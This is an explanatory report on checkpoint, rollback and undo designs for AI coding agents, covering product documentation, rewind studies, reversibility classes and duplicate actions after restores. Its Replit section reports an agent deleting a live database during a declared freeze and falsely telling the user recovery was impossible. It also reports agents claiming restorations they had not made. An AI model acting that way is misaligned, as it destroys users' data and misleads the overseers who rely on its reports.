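Replit's agent works on a whole application, including its database. It makes checkpoints at milestones, such as after finishing a feature or before trying to fix a critical problem. Each checkpoint includes the files, installed packages, conversation and database contents. In June 2026, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* said that a rollback did not restore the database unless the user selected it. Replit's newer guide to data recovery says that the development database, which holds test data, rolls back with the code. According to Replit, the confirmation dialog lists the files, the development database and the agent's memory as what will be restored.

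A Replit user can also roll forward to a later checkpoint after looking around an earlier one, so going back too far does much less harm. Once the user makes new changes, the later checkpoints become part of an alternate branch of the project's history.

A checkpoint rollback never changes production data. The user can restore a production database separately to any second within a set period, seven days by default, and can look at the old data in a read-only view first. After restoring it, they can go further back but not forward. To return code and production data to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the application again. Keeping code and production data separate makes sense because customers may have placed orders since the checkpoint, and a developer undoing a design change would not want to erase them. But it also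 means that old code can end up running on a newer database whose structure it doesn't fit.

Conductor deletes more. According to its *Checkpoints* documentation, reverting to an earlier message permanently removes that message and everything after it, and undoes all code changes made since. The agent keeps no knowledge of the deleted part. The code and the conversation therefore match, but a user who picks the wrong message cannot recover the deleted messages. Conductor also advises caution when several chats are running in the same workspace.

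Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, likewise restores files and conversation together, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind* (updated 17 November 2026). It saves copies of the files that the agent edits, but misses changes made by shell commands and connected tools. It also restores whole files. Suppose the agent changes the billing code, and the employee then corrects tax rates by hand in the same file. Restoring the earlier checkpoint removes both the agent's changes and the employee's corrections. In *Never lose your way*, Kiro's announcement of the feature, Vogel and Kiuna warn about this and recommend version control for anyone who edits the same files as the agent. The same thing can happen in Claude Code, which also restores whole files.

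Kiro has two other ways of going back. "Revert" undoes the file changes from the agent's latest turn and keeps the conversation. "Fork conversation" starts a new chat from an earlier turn and does not change the files. In Kiro's command-line version, `/rewind` creates this fork. The same command in Claude Code opens a menu that can delete files, so someone who switches between the two could easily expect the wrong result. Kiro's command-line version also has file checkpoints, but they are experimental and, according to Kiro, last only for the current session.

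### What the user should know before a restore

Companies present checkpoints as a reason to supervise less. Cline suggests letting the agent move fast instead of reviewing every change before approving it, because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". Salesforce encourages users to rely more confidently on automatic approval, since they can always roll back. This advice is reasonable for mistakes that a checkpoint can undo. Users who follow it need to know which mistakes those are, preferably before the agent starts and at the latest before they confirm a restore.

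Existing products provide parts of this. Replit's dialog shows what will be rolled back, and its read-only view lets people inspect old production data without restoring it. Agentforce has a "Compare" button that shows which files have changed. Claude Code reports that it "skipped N files" only after the restore, and names them only in a log that the user must have switched on beforehand. Showing the names before the user confirms would be more useful.

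In the billing case, a good dialog would show the lines of code about to change, warn the employee that their tax corrections are among them, and show whether the conversation will be rewound too. An application cannot always detect what a shell command changed, but the trace contains the command. The dialog could therefore list every command and outside tool the agent has used since the checkpoint, under a heading such as "These effects may remain". The employee would see the command that added the credits and know to check the accounts.

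The dialog should also state whether the user can undo the restore, because people may not realise they chose the wrong checkpoint until they see the result. Better still, the application could save the current state just before the restore.

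## After a rewind, should the agent know what went wrong?

A full rewind removes the failed attempt from both the agent's context and the files. The attempt can no longer mislead the agent, but the agent may repeat it. Chase left open whether agents do better when their mistakes stay in memory, and people who build agents disagree.

Suppose the billing agent broke refunds by merging two refund functions to tidy the code, and the employee rewinds to just before the merge. If the agent remembers nothing, merging the functions will look as sensible as it did the first time. If the whole attempt stays in its context, the agent knows that refunds broke, but it also reads its own arguments for the merge and descriptions of code that no longer exists. A third option is to restore the old state and add a short lesson, such as "Keep the refund functions separate, because only one of them handles partial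 refunds." Two studies from August and September 2026 found that agents completed more tasks this way than with either the restored state or the lesson alone.

### Keeping or removing the failed attempt

In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) advises developers to leave wrong turns in the context. Ji, who helped build the general-purpose agent Manus, argues that a model is less likely to repeat a failed action if its context includes the action and the resulting error message. Ji bases this advice on experience with Manus and reports no measurements.

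Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite. If Claude reads five files and then tries something that fails, Anthropic says it is often better to rewind to just after Claude read the files and write a new prompt that explains what to avoid than to type a correction. This is the third design, with a person writing the lesson. The user can also have Claude write it by choosing "Summarize from here", which Anthropic compares to a message from Claude to its earlier self. This option does not restore the files.

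There is some evidence that past errors mislead models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors when their context contained earlier errors of their own, and did better when they saw only the most recent turns. The models only had to look up values and keep a running total. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before they answer, as current agents usually do.

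Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test closer to an agent's normal work. Letta, which develops agents with long-term memory, had a weak model attempt command-line tasks, kept the runs that failed and asked other models to finish the job. These models did best when they received only the environment the weak model had left behind, worse when they also got a summary of its actions, and worst with the full history. The models are now old and the mistakes were not their own, but the result suggests that a summary of earlier actions can do harm when the environment is still damaged.

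### How AgentRewind works

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe software that lets an agent rewind its own work:

1. Before each decision by the model, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint that pairs the context with a copy of the workspace, the folder in which the agent works.
2. An agent that has stopped making progress calls a tool that lists up to 80 checkpoints and summarises what happened after each.
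3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as an assumption that proved false or another approach to try.
4. AgentRewind returns the files and the context to that checkpoint. It then adds the note to the context, together with the notes from any earlier rewinds.
5. The agent continues from there, without the failed attempt in its context.

Because every decision has a checkpoint, the agent can return to the middle of its work, which a Claude Code user cannot do. The copies of the workspace also include changes made by shell commands, but leave out some files, such as `.env`. AgentRewind takes the results of earlier tool calls from its log instead of running the tools again, so an email sent before the checkpoint does not go out twice. It cannot undo anything outside the workspace, such as an email sent after the checkpoint.

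### What happened on MettleBench

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. The agent never sees the list. When it submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it has not met, and can then try again. The run ends in failure if five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

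In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's Git history and also rescue colleagues' work that is no longer on any branch. Removing the passwords completely involves deleting data that no branch refers to, including the lost work. An agent that removes the passwords first therefore destroys the work and can recover it only from an earlier copy. Every task can be solved without going back if the agent does things in the right order.

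With the model GPT-5.4, an agent that simply continued after each rejection completed 62.2% of the tasks. An agent that started again from scratch each time, with a record of its earlier failures, completed 78.0%. With AgentRewind, the figure was 87.8%. The researchers then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| Version | Files go back | Context goes back | Lesson added | Tasks completed |
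|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | No | No | No | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.8% |
| Without environment rewind | No | Yes | Yes | 43.9% |
| Without context rewind | Yes | No | Yes | 65.9% |
| Without memory | Yes | Yes | No | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than an agent that could not rewind at all. Without environment rewind, the agent's context no longer matched its files, as happens when only the conversation is restored in Claude Code, and the lesson evidently did not make up for that mismatch.

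Without memory, the agent returned to exactly the context in which it had gone wrong. The researchers had also set the model's temperature, which controls how much its choices vary, to zero, so the agent was especially likely to repeat the same action. Rewinding without memory might therefore do less harm in a product whose model varies more.

The version that rewound the files but not the context did only slightly better than continuing. This fits the view that a failed attempt left in the context misleads the agent. However, the context also contained outdated descriptions of the files, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

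AgentRewind also helped a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, which went from 33.7% to 51.2%. Starting again with a record of failures raised it to 43.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from the AgentRewind result. GPT-5.4 also improved in two other harnesses, by 23 and 16 percentage points. The benefit was small on short tasks and much larger on longer ones.

### Other tests of AgentRewind

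The improvement was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks from other researchers. GPT-5.4 completed 78.7% of them by continuing and 83.1% with AgentRewind, a difference of four tasks. Restarting with a record of failures did worst, at 70.8%, although it had beaten continuing on MettleBench. Rewinding probably helps more on MettleBench because its tasks involve many operations that are hard to reverse, such as rewriting Git history. The Terminal-Bench result may be a better estimate of how much a typical user would gain.

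Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs, made two copies of each with the same files and context, and had an agent continue each copy. They told both agents that the run had failed repeatedly and asked them to try something different, but only one could rewind. The agent that could rewind rescued 15 of the 50 runs, and the other rescued 4. The comparison is fair because both agents inherited the same mistakes. Even with rewinding, 35 runs still failed.

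A task involving Astropy, a software library for astronomy, shows how the methods differ. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair the library and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were damaged on purpose, to test whether the library would reject them, and had to stay unchanged. All three methods ran into trouble at the catalogue:

- **Continuing:** The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid ones. It later made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
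- **Starting again:** Each restart brought back the original files but discarded the repairs to the library. After 26 restarts, the agent met 8 requirements.
- **AgentRewind:** The agent made the same mistake with the setting, then returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program. This kept the repairs and restored the six files, and the note warned it about the setting. It met all 10 requirements.

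### Adding a reviewer

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back and how far. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives these decisions to a reviewer, the same model with different instructions. The agent can request a rollback and state a reason, but the reviewer can refuse. The reviewer also checks the work every four to eight steps for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or actions that have no effect. If an action failed only because the agent was in the wrong place, for example, the reviewer should let the agent correct that and carry on instead of rolling back.

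Once the reviewer approves a rollback, the model first narrows the search to the part of the trace that probably contains the cause. It then selects the latest checkpoint in that part where the obstacle is absent, so the agent loses as little good work as possible. The lesson kept after the rollback records the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the current state of the work because the rollback may have changed it.

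Yu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and research questions. Across three models, it had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. On ScienceWorld, the set of science experiments, they also tested the lesson and the rollback separately:

| Tasks completed on ScienceWorld | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
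|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 31.4% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Lesson only | 34.0% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Rollback only | 35.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Both | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

In both studies, a restored state and a lesson worked best together. Either one alone helped a little on ScienceWorld, but two of AgentRewind's incomplete versions did worse than continuing. The set-ups explain at least part of this difference. The lesson-only agent on ScienceWorld kept both its context and its environment, so the two still matched. The rollback-only agent did not see the lesson, but the reviewer that managed its rollbacks did.

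### When the lesson is wrong

A wrong lesson can be worse than none, because it survives the rewind that removes everything else. Yu and colleagues describe a household task in which the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, which filled its only hand, so the simulator returned "Nothing happens" each time it tried to take the cloth. The lesson included the model's mistaken conclusion that the cloth could not be picked up. A later rollback returned the agent to the start with an empty hand, but the lesson still discouraged it from taking the cloth. It picked up the towel again and never completed the task.

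A lesson can also be too vague to help. In another run, the agent had read a recipe that said to mix paper with red paint. Its first attempt to pick up the paper failed, and it kept getting lessons about finding the correct name or method. Over 14 rollbacks, it tried 39 ways of referring to the paper and never tried to mix anything.

A person who read either lesson would probably have spotted the problem quickly. An application could therefore show the user the lesson and let them edit it before the agent continues. Reviewing the lesson takes much less time than reading the whole failed attempt.

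The lesson also needs to include anything the rewind could not undo. Yu and colleagues leave out the current state, which is sensible when a rollback restores everything the agent changed. But if the billing agent rewinds to before step 4, the customers keep their credits, so the lesson should record that 400 accounts have already received one and that 340 of those credits are wrong.

### Who should start a rewind?

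In the AgentRewind experiments, the agent started every rewind, but after each failed submission the checking program sent it a message that described what was wrong and asked it to decide whether to repair its work or go back. The billing agent would get no such message, because its tests pass. The reviewer designed by Yu and colleagues needs no checklist, but it might not notice the error either, because every action by the billing agent has the intended effect. Both studies show that agents complete more tasks when they can rewind, but no user took part in the runs, so the studies do not show that people supervise agents better.

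Agents may rarely try to go back unless prompted. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took successful runs, had a model push them off course and observed whether the agents returned to the earlier state. The agents had no checkpoints, so they had to undo the changes themselves, and they seldom tried. When the researchers explicitly told a model to restore a particular earlier state, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average. Even then, recovery was unreliable, and some agents carried on as if they had restored the old state when they had not. Saved checkpoints would avoid much of this difficulty, but something would still have to trigger their use.

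Agents and people are suited to initiating different rewinds. An agent can respond to a failed test at any hour and search hundreds of steps for the right checkpoint. A person may know things that aren't in the context, such as the date of the software update or how many credits the company expected to give. It makes sense to let the agent rewind by itself when a test fails and its changes are confined to a workspace, and to let the user rewind whenever the result isn't what they wanted.

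If the agent can rewind by itself, the user also needs to know when it does. A rewind removes the failed attempt from the context, so a user who reads only the final conversation might think the agent succeeded on the first try. AgentRewind keeps a log of abandoned attempts, which an application could include in the trace it shows the user.

There is much less research on rewinds started by people. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 14 participants a tool for returning a team of agents to an earlier message and editing it. They often made instructions more specific, simplified the agents' tasks or changed the agents' plan. One remaining difficulty was telling whether an edit had made any difference. The participants knew they were looking for errors in failed runs, so the study provides little evidence about whether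 users would realise they needed to rewind.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary spreadsheet agent with one that paused at each important step. Sixteen people used both. With the second agent, they could correct a step, have it redo the later ones and switch back to the original version. They caught errors that, according to the researchers, a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. But the second agent also explained its steps and waited for the user before continuing, so it is unclear from the study how much the ability to go back contributed. In an earlier trial with eight people, five hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict what would change afterwards. Participants also complained that they could not revert a step, which suggests that being able to do so easily could make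 people more willing to intervene.

A test of rewinding with human users would need to vary only the rewind feature. Researchers could give people jobs like the billing task and plant errors in some of the runs, including errors that no automatic test detects. One group could only type corrections, another could restore a checkpoint, and a third could restore a checkpoint and add a lesson. The researchers should first measure how many of the errors people notice, and how many actions after each error they notice it. They should also record whether people rewind to before the cause or only to before the symptom, and whether the lesson they add is true.

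When assessing the final result, the researchers should count everything the agent changed, including emails and credits that the rewind did not undo. They should also measure time, because rewinding is meant to save the user's attention. Runs without a planted error would show how often people throw away good work. As with an edited Playbook in Devin, one attempt is not enough to judge a correction, so the researchers would have to repeat each continuation several times.

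## Which actions cannot be undone?

A checkpoint can cover files, a conversation or a whole machine, but the billing agent's credits and emails lie outside all of these. Whether anyone can reverse them depends on more than the existence of an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the earlier state in full.
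2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The agent's edit to the billing code meets all three conditions if the code is in Git and the company has not yet published the new version. The credits meet the first two if the agent recorded every balance beforehand and is allowed to change balances, but they fail the third once a customer opens their account and sees the new balance. The emails fail the third condition as soon as they arrive.

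When exact restoration is impossible, compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one, may still work. For example, a charge can cancel a wrong credit, which corrects the customer's balance but leaves two extra entries on their statement. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if the cost of offsetting it is limited and known, and the person responsible accepts whatever difference remains. The existence of a refund command is not enough to show that an action meets these conditions.

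The difference between compensation and restoration can be tiny. In one of their tests, an agent's tool created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and the researchers then deleted the table. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. The deletion therefore compensated for the action without fully restoring the database, though hardly anyone would mind.

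### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4. Their definitions sort the steps of the billing job roughly as follows:

| Class | What recovery requires | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the code, looking up customers, running tests that change nothing outside themselves |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing the code before the company publishes it |
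| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Adding credits that the company can deduct again |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | None of the five steps, but getting back credits that customers have spent could take this much |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make up for it | Emailing the customers |

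A correction email might clear up some of the confusion, but the customers have still read the first one. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

R3 also covers changes to access rights and to whether a service is running. Fortune (2026) reported a case that fits R3. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the automation treated the live site as safe to delete because of a setup mistake on a new laptop. It destroyed the site and a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data only with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

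The classes measure how hard recovery is, not how bad the mistake is. An email wishing a customer a pleasant weekend is R4 even though it is harmless, and a million wrong credits could be ruinous but still R2. Later actions can also change an action's class. The company can quietly deduct 340 credits that nobody has noticed, but after step 5, deducting them would break a written promise.

Some cases are debatable, such as issuing a credit when the billing system automatically notifies the customer. Waghmare and Sufi treat the notification as incidental and rate the action by whether the credit is recoverable. A stricter reader could put the credit in R4 because the customer now knows about the money.

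A tool's name is often not enough to determine its class, because one database tool may accept both a harmless query and a command that deletes everything. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class each tool by the broadest effect it can have and lower the class only for specific, recognised inputs. A tool that their software doesn't recognise gets R4 unless trusted information from the tool's maker supports a lower class. They also rate SQLite's general tool for changing data R4. Adding credits through a similar tool would therefore start at R4, although a tool that could only add credits might be R2. A company can lower a class for its own set-up if it records the reason, unless the action discloses something to outsiders.

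### How reliable are the labels?

With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They labeled 62.1% of the tools R0 (changes nothing), 5.8% R1, 3.4% R2, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4 (irreversible). More than half of the tools that change anything were R4. These percentages don't account for how often agents use each tool, so the share of agent actions that are irreversible may differ.

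Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels and disagreed with almost half. An AI proposed most of the new ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept their class, 67 moved to a higher one and 6 moved to a lower one. The review agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only 1 of the 31 R1 labels. It moved 15 of the R1 tools to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

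Doubts matter most for R1, because that is the class in which a user could let an agent act and rely on going back. It is unclear which set of labels is better. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The review also had errors. For example, it rated a browser search tool R0 but overlooked an option that makes the tool write a file. Independent reviewers working from the same written assumptions would provide a much better test.

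Tool makers can already attach hints to MCP tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy it. For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the class based on the hints differed from the draft label. The hints can't indicate whether an action can be compensated for, so no tool could be classified as R2 from its hints.

The classes did not reduce approval prompts when Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though an application could use them to let restorable changes through without approval. In the 1,209 runs without a planted attack, a rule based on the classes would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The class-based rule required approval for everything from R2 upwards, and it raised to R4 any action that could send data to an unapproved destination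 after the agent had read some data.

The agents in these runs apparently made very few changes that the classes could exempt. Even simulating a saved copy before suitable file changes removed only one prompt from the runs without an attack. About 92% of those runs were customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. A coding agent makes many more private file edits, so the classes might save it more prompts, but nobody has shown this yet.

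The class-based rule did better on attacks. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The class-based rule would have triggered a question about that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the simple rule. The whole difference came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way of leaking data.

### How a restore can erase a colleague's work

As Kiro warns its users, putting back an old copy of a file also removes any corrections that a colleague has made to it since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four small text files, with the same results for each file:

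| Later edit by someone else | Put back the whole old file | Put it back only if nobody has edited it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| In a separate paragraph | Later edit lost | No change, left to a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | No change, left to a person | No change, left to a person |

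A three-way merge uses three versions of the file: the version before the agent's edit, the version just after it, and the current version. Comparing the first two shows what the agent changed, and comparing the last two shows what a colleague has changed since. The software then reverses the agent's change and keeps the colleague's. If both changed the same line, the software can't determine what the line should be and leaves the decision to a person.

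The merge compares text and doesn't check whether the result works. If the colleague's new code calls a function that the agent wrote in another part of the file, the merge can remove the function without finding any conflict. The employee should therefore rerun the tests after a merge.

The same danger exists in databases. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a table and somebody later added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table restored the database's earlier state exactly, but it also destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database before the agent's action with the database after the undo would have counted this as a success.

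A safer method is to reverse a change only where the value is still the one the agent wrote. The researchers saved the old values before an update, then ran a reverse update with this condition. It restored the affected row and kept later changes to other rows. If someone had since changed the affected row, the reverse update did not alter it. In the billing job, this method would deduct a credit from each customer whose balance had not changed since step 4 and leave the others for the employee to review. The researchers made the changes one at a time, so they did not test what happens if a customer spends the credit during the reversal.

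A common way to undo a Git commit, which is a saved set of changes, is to tell Git to go back by one commit. In the tests, this worked for an ordinary commit by the agent. But if a colleague had committed afterwards, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. If the agent's commit had completed a merge, going back did not restore everything, because Git had lost its record that a merge was in progress.

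In the last set of tests, the researchers entered drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, which supports formatting, was lost in all three. When the page had saved a plain text box after every keystroke, the text came back in every browser. The researchers automated the browsers differently, which may account for some of the difference between them. Still, closing a tab could be undone on some pages but not others, and an agent can't easily tell which kind of page it is on when it closes a tab containing someone's unfinished message.

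Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so they show how an undo can go wrong but not how often it does.

### What people mean by "undo"

Long before AI agents, researchers building editors that let several people write in one document at once had to work out how to undo a change when other changes had followed it. Dix's *Moving Between Contexts* describes the basic case: Alison makes a change, Brian makes another, and Alison presses undo. The editor could reverse Brian's change, which is the latest, or Alison's own last change. Alison almost certainly wants to undo her own, but that is harder to provide.

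An editor can undo Alison's change after Brian has made his if the order of the two changes doesn't matter. It then treats Alison's change as the latest one and removes it. Text makes this difficult because changes shift each other's positions. If Alison adds a word at the end of a line and Brian then types eight characters at the start, Alison's word moves eight places to the right, and the editor will delete the wrong letters unless it accounts for the move. If Brian has edited Alison's word itself, there may be no sensible way to remove one change and keep the other. Dix points out that a person working alone faces the same problem when they realise that the mistake was an earlier action rather than their latest one.

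In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) generalized from shared editors and treated undo as "a user intention to be supported by the system" rather than a command for programmers to implement. The user wants to get back to a good situation and, as *Reflections on Undo* later explained, can use any function of the system to do so.

This fits agents well. An employee who tells the billing agent to undo the 400 credits probably wants only 340 of them removed, because the other 60 customers really are owed money. Restoring the accounts to their exact state before step 4 would remove all 400. Making 340 deductions would do what the employee meant, even though the deductions are compensation rather than an exact restoration. If the emails have already gone out, the employee may decide that the best remedy is to let everyone keep the money.

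The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction* distinguishes backward recovery, which returns to an earlier state, from forward recovery, which starts from the present state and works towards the goal. It advises designers to find out which one the user wants. An agent could ask before it reverses anything, with a question such as "Remove all 400 credits, or only the 340 that customers weren't owed?"

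Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) argued in *Alas I am Undone* that people who are used to a good undo function take more risks and so make more mistakes, including some that undo doesn't cover. Their example was Microsoft Word 5.1, where undo nearly always worked but stopped working if the user switched to or from the outline view. In Word 6 the user could go back 100 steps, but touching the space bar after going back too far made it impossible to return to the later text. They argued from two versions of one program and did not measure anyone's behaviour. Still, the same worry is reasonable when people are advised to let coding agents move fast because checkpoints make mistakes easy to reverse. A user who gets used to reversing file edits may pay less attention when the same agent sends an email.

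### Why an agent may pay twice

A rewind can create a new mistake outside the computer. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give this example:

1. The user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer.
2. The next step crashes the agent, and the software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
3. The agent's context no longer mentions the transfer, so the agent makes it again with a new reference number.
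4. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number and accepts it. Bob now has $1,000.

Banks and payment services use reference numbers to avoid processing the same request twice. This works for ordinary programs, which send an identical request when they retry. But a language model writes a new request each time, which may differ slightly even at temperature zero because hardware rounding can change the model's output.

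Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint led to a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 trials without one did. The test was small, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to that model. They also found reports of repeated actions or similar side effects for all 12 agent frameworks and products they surveyed. For instance, CrewAI users complained that their agents had resent emails. Not all of these reports involved a checkpoint.

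AgentRewind's log only prevents the agent from repeating calls made before the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible outside action where a rewind cannot remove the record. After a restore, a model compares each new request with the log. The model ignores details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compares those that show the agent's intent, such as the recipient and the amount. If the new request matches an old one, the software returns the recorded reply instead of running the action again. If the request differs, for example by naming another recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly chooses to start a new branch of the work.

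Suppose the billing agent added each credit with a separate call. The employee then rewinds to before step 4 and explains that only 60 customers paid twice. When the agent tries to credit those 60, the software recognises the requests and returns the earlier replies, so nobody gets a second credit. The 340 wrong credits remain, but the log lists them, and the employee can have the agent reverse them.

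When making this comparison, the model might suppress the second of two equal payments that the company really does owe someone, or fail to recognise a repeat in different words. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built the system when they described it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), published five months later, tested five frameworks for related faults and provided a working fix of the same general kind.

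A simpler precaution for payments is to have the harness derive the reference number from details that stay the same, such as the customer's account and the invoice, instead of letting the model make one up. A repeated payment then carries the same reference, so the bank can recognise it. Email usually has no such check, so the sender has to keep a record of what was sent.

There is little research on these questions. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information over time and found that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving it than on recovering from errors in it. They also argue that an agent's outside commitments should remain traceable to whatever authorised them. In the billing job, that would mean being able to trace any of the 400 credits back to the false conclusion at step 1.

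### The deleted database at Replit

The most widely reported deletion by a coding agent was reversible, although the agent had told the user it was not. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission, but it deleted the application's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

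When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed this at first, but on 19 July he tried the rollback and it worked. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces his post about this from The Register. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation had already said that a rollback included database changes.

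Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a statement that NDTV printed. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said users could restore a backup with one click if the agent made a mistake. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he said the agent gave the false answer about recovery because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

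That explanation is plausible. Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on what backups exist and who may restore them, and an agent that can't look this up may still give a confident answer. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known this. Users shouldn't have to know it. An application can check for backups itself and show them next to the agent's answer. Falsely telling a user that a backup exists would be just as harmful, because the user may then approve a deletion.

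Replit also changed the design that had made the deletion possible. At the time, an application used one database for both development and live data, so an agent meant only for development work could reach the live records. Replit began to separate the two within days, and its agent now reads live data through a read replica, a copy that it cannot change. Lemkin could recover his live data with an ordinary rollback because everything was in one database, but Replit users now have to restore live data separately.

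## When should the agent stop for a person?

The billing agent should ask before it sends emails, because nobody can take them back. It is less obvious whether it should also ask before editing code that the employee can restore. An agent can stop for a person after writing its plan, before every action, at a few chosen points, or only when it has finished.

Reviewing the plan takes one interruption and can clear up a misunderstanding before the agent starts work, but it can't reveal mistakes the agent later makes in carrying out the plan. Approving every action gives the user a chance to catch each mistake before it affects later steps, but can take almost as much attention as doing the job by hand. Checking only the result takes the least attention, but one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Stopping at selected points is a compromise between these approaches, but someone has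 to choose the points.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action as agents take on longer tasks, so they should decide at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A designer applying this advice as a rule has to weigh these factors against the user's time.

### Act, ask or do nothing

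*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut, an experimental add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook, decided whether to ask the user before acting. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted this, or did nothing.

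The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

expected value of acting = p × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when the user does not)

The same formula gives the expected value of asking and of doing nothing. Take these invented values:

| Option | User wants the action | User does not want it |
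|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Asking is worth slightly less than guessing right because it interrupts the user. With these values, LookOut should do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when p is between 40% and 60%. If a wrong action does harm, so that its value is −3 instead of 0, LookOut should act without asking only when p is above 95%. Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

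Horvitz also had LookOut wait longer before offering help with long messages, because people took longer to turn to their calendar after reading them. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it. If it could not work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. The billing agent could similarly prepare credits only for customers whose records clearly show two charges and leave the rest for the employee.

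Later work extends the rule. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes software that sorts an agent's proposed actions into those to execute, ask about or refuse. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks information can search for it or ask, and the best choice depends on how many searches have already failed. An agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask sooner, presumably because it can work on something else while it waits.

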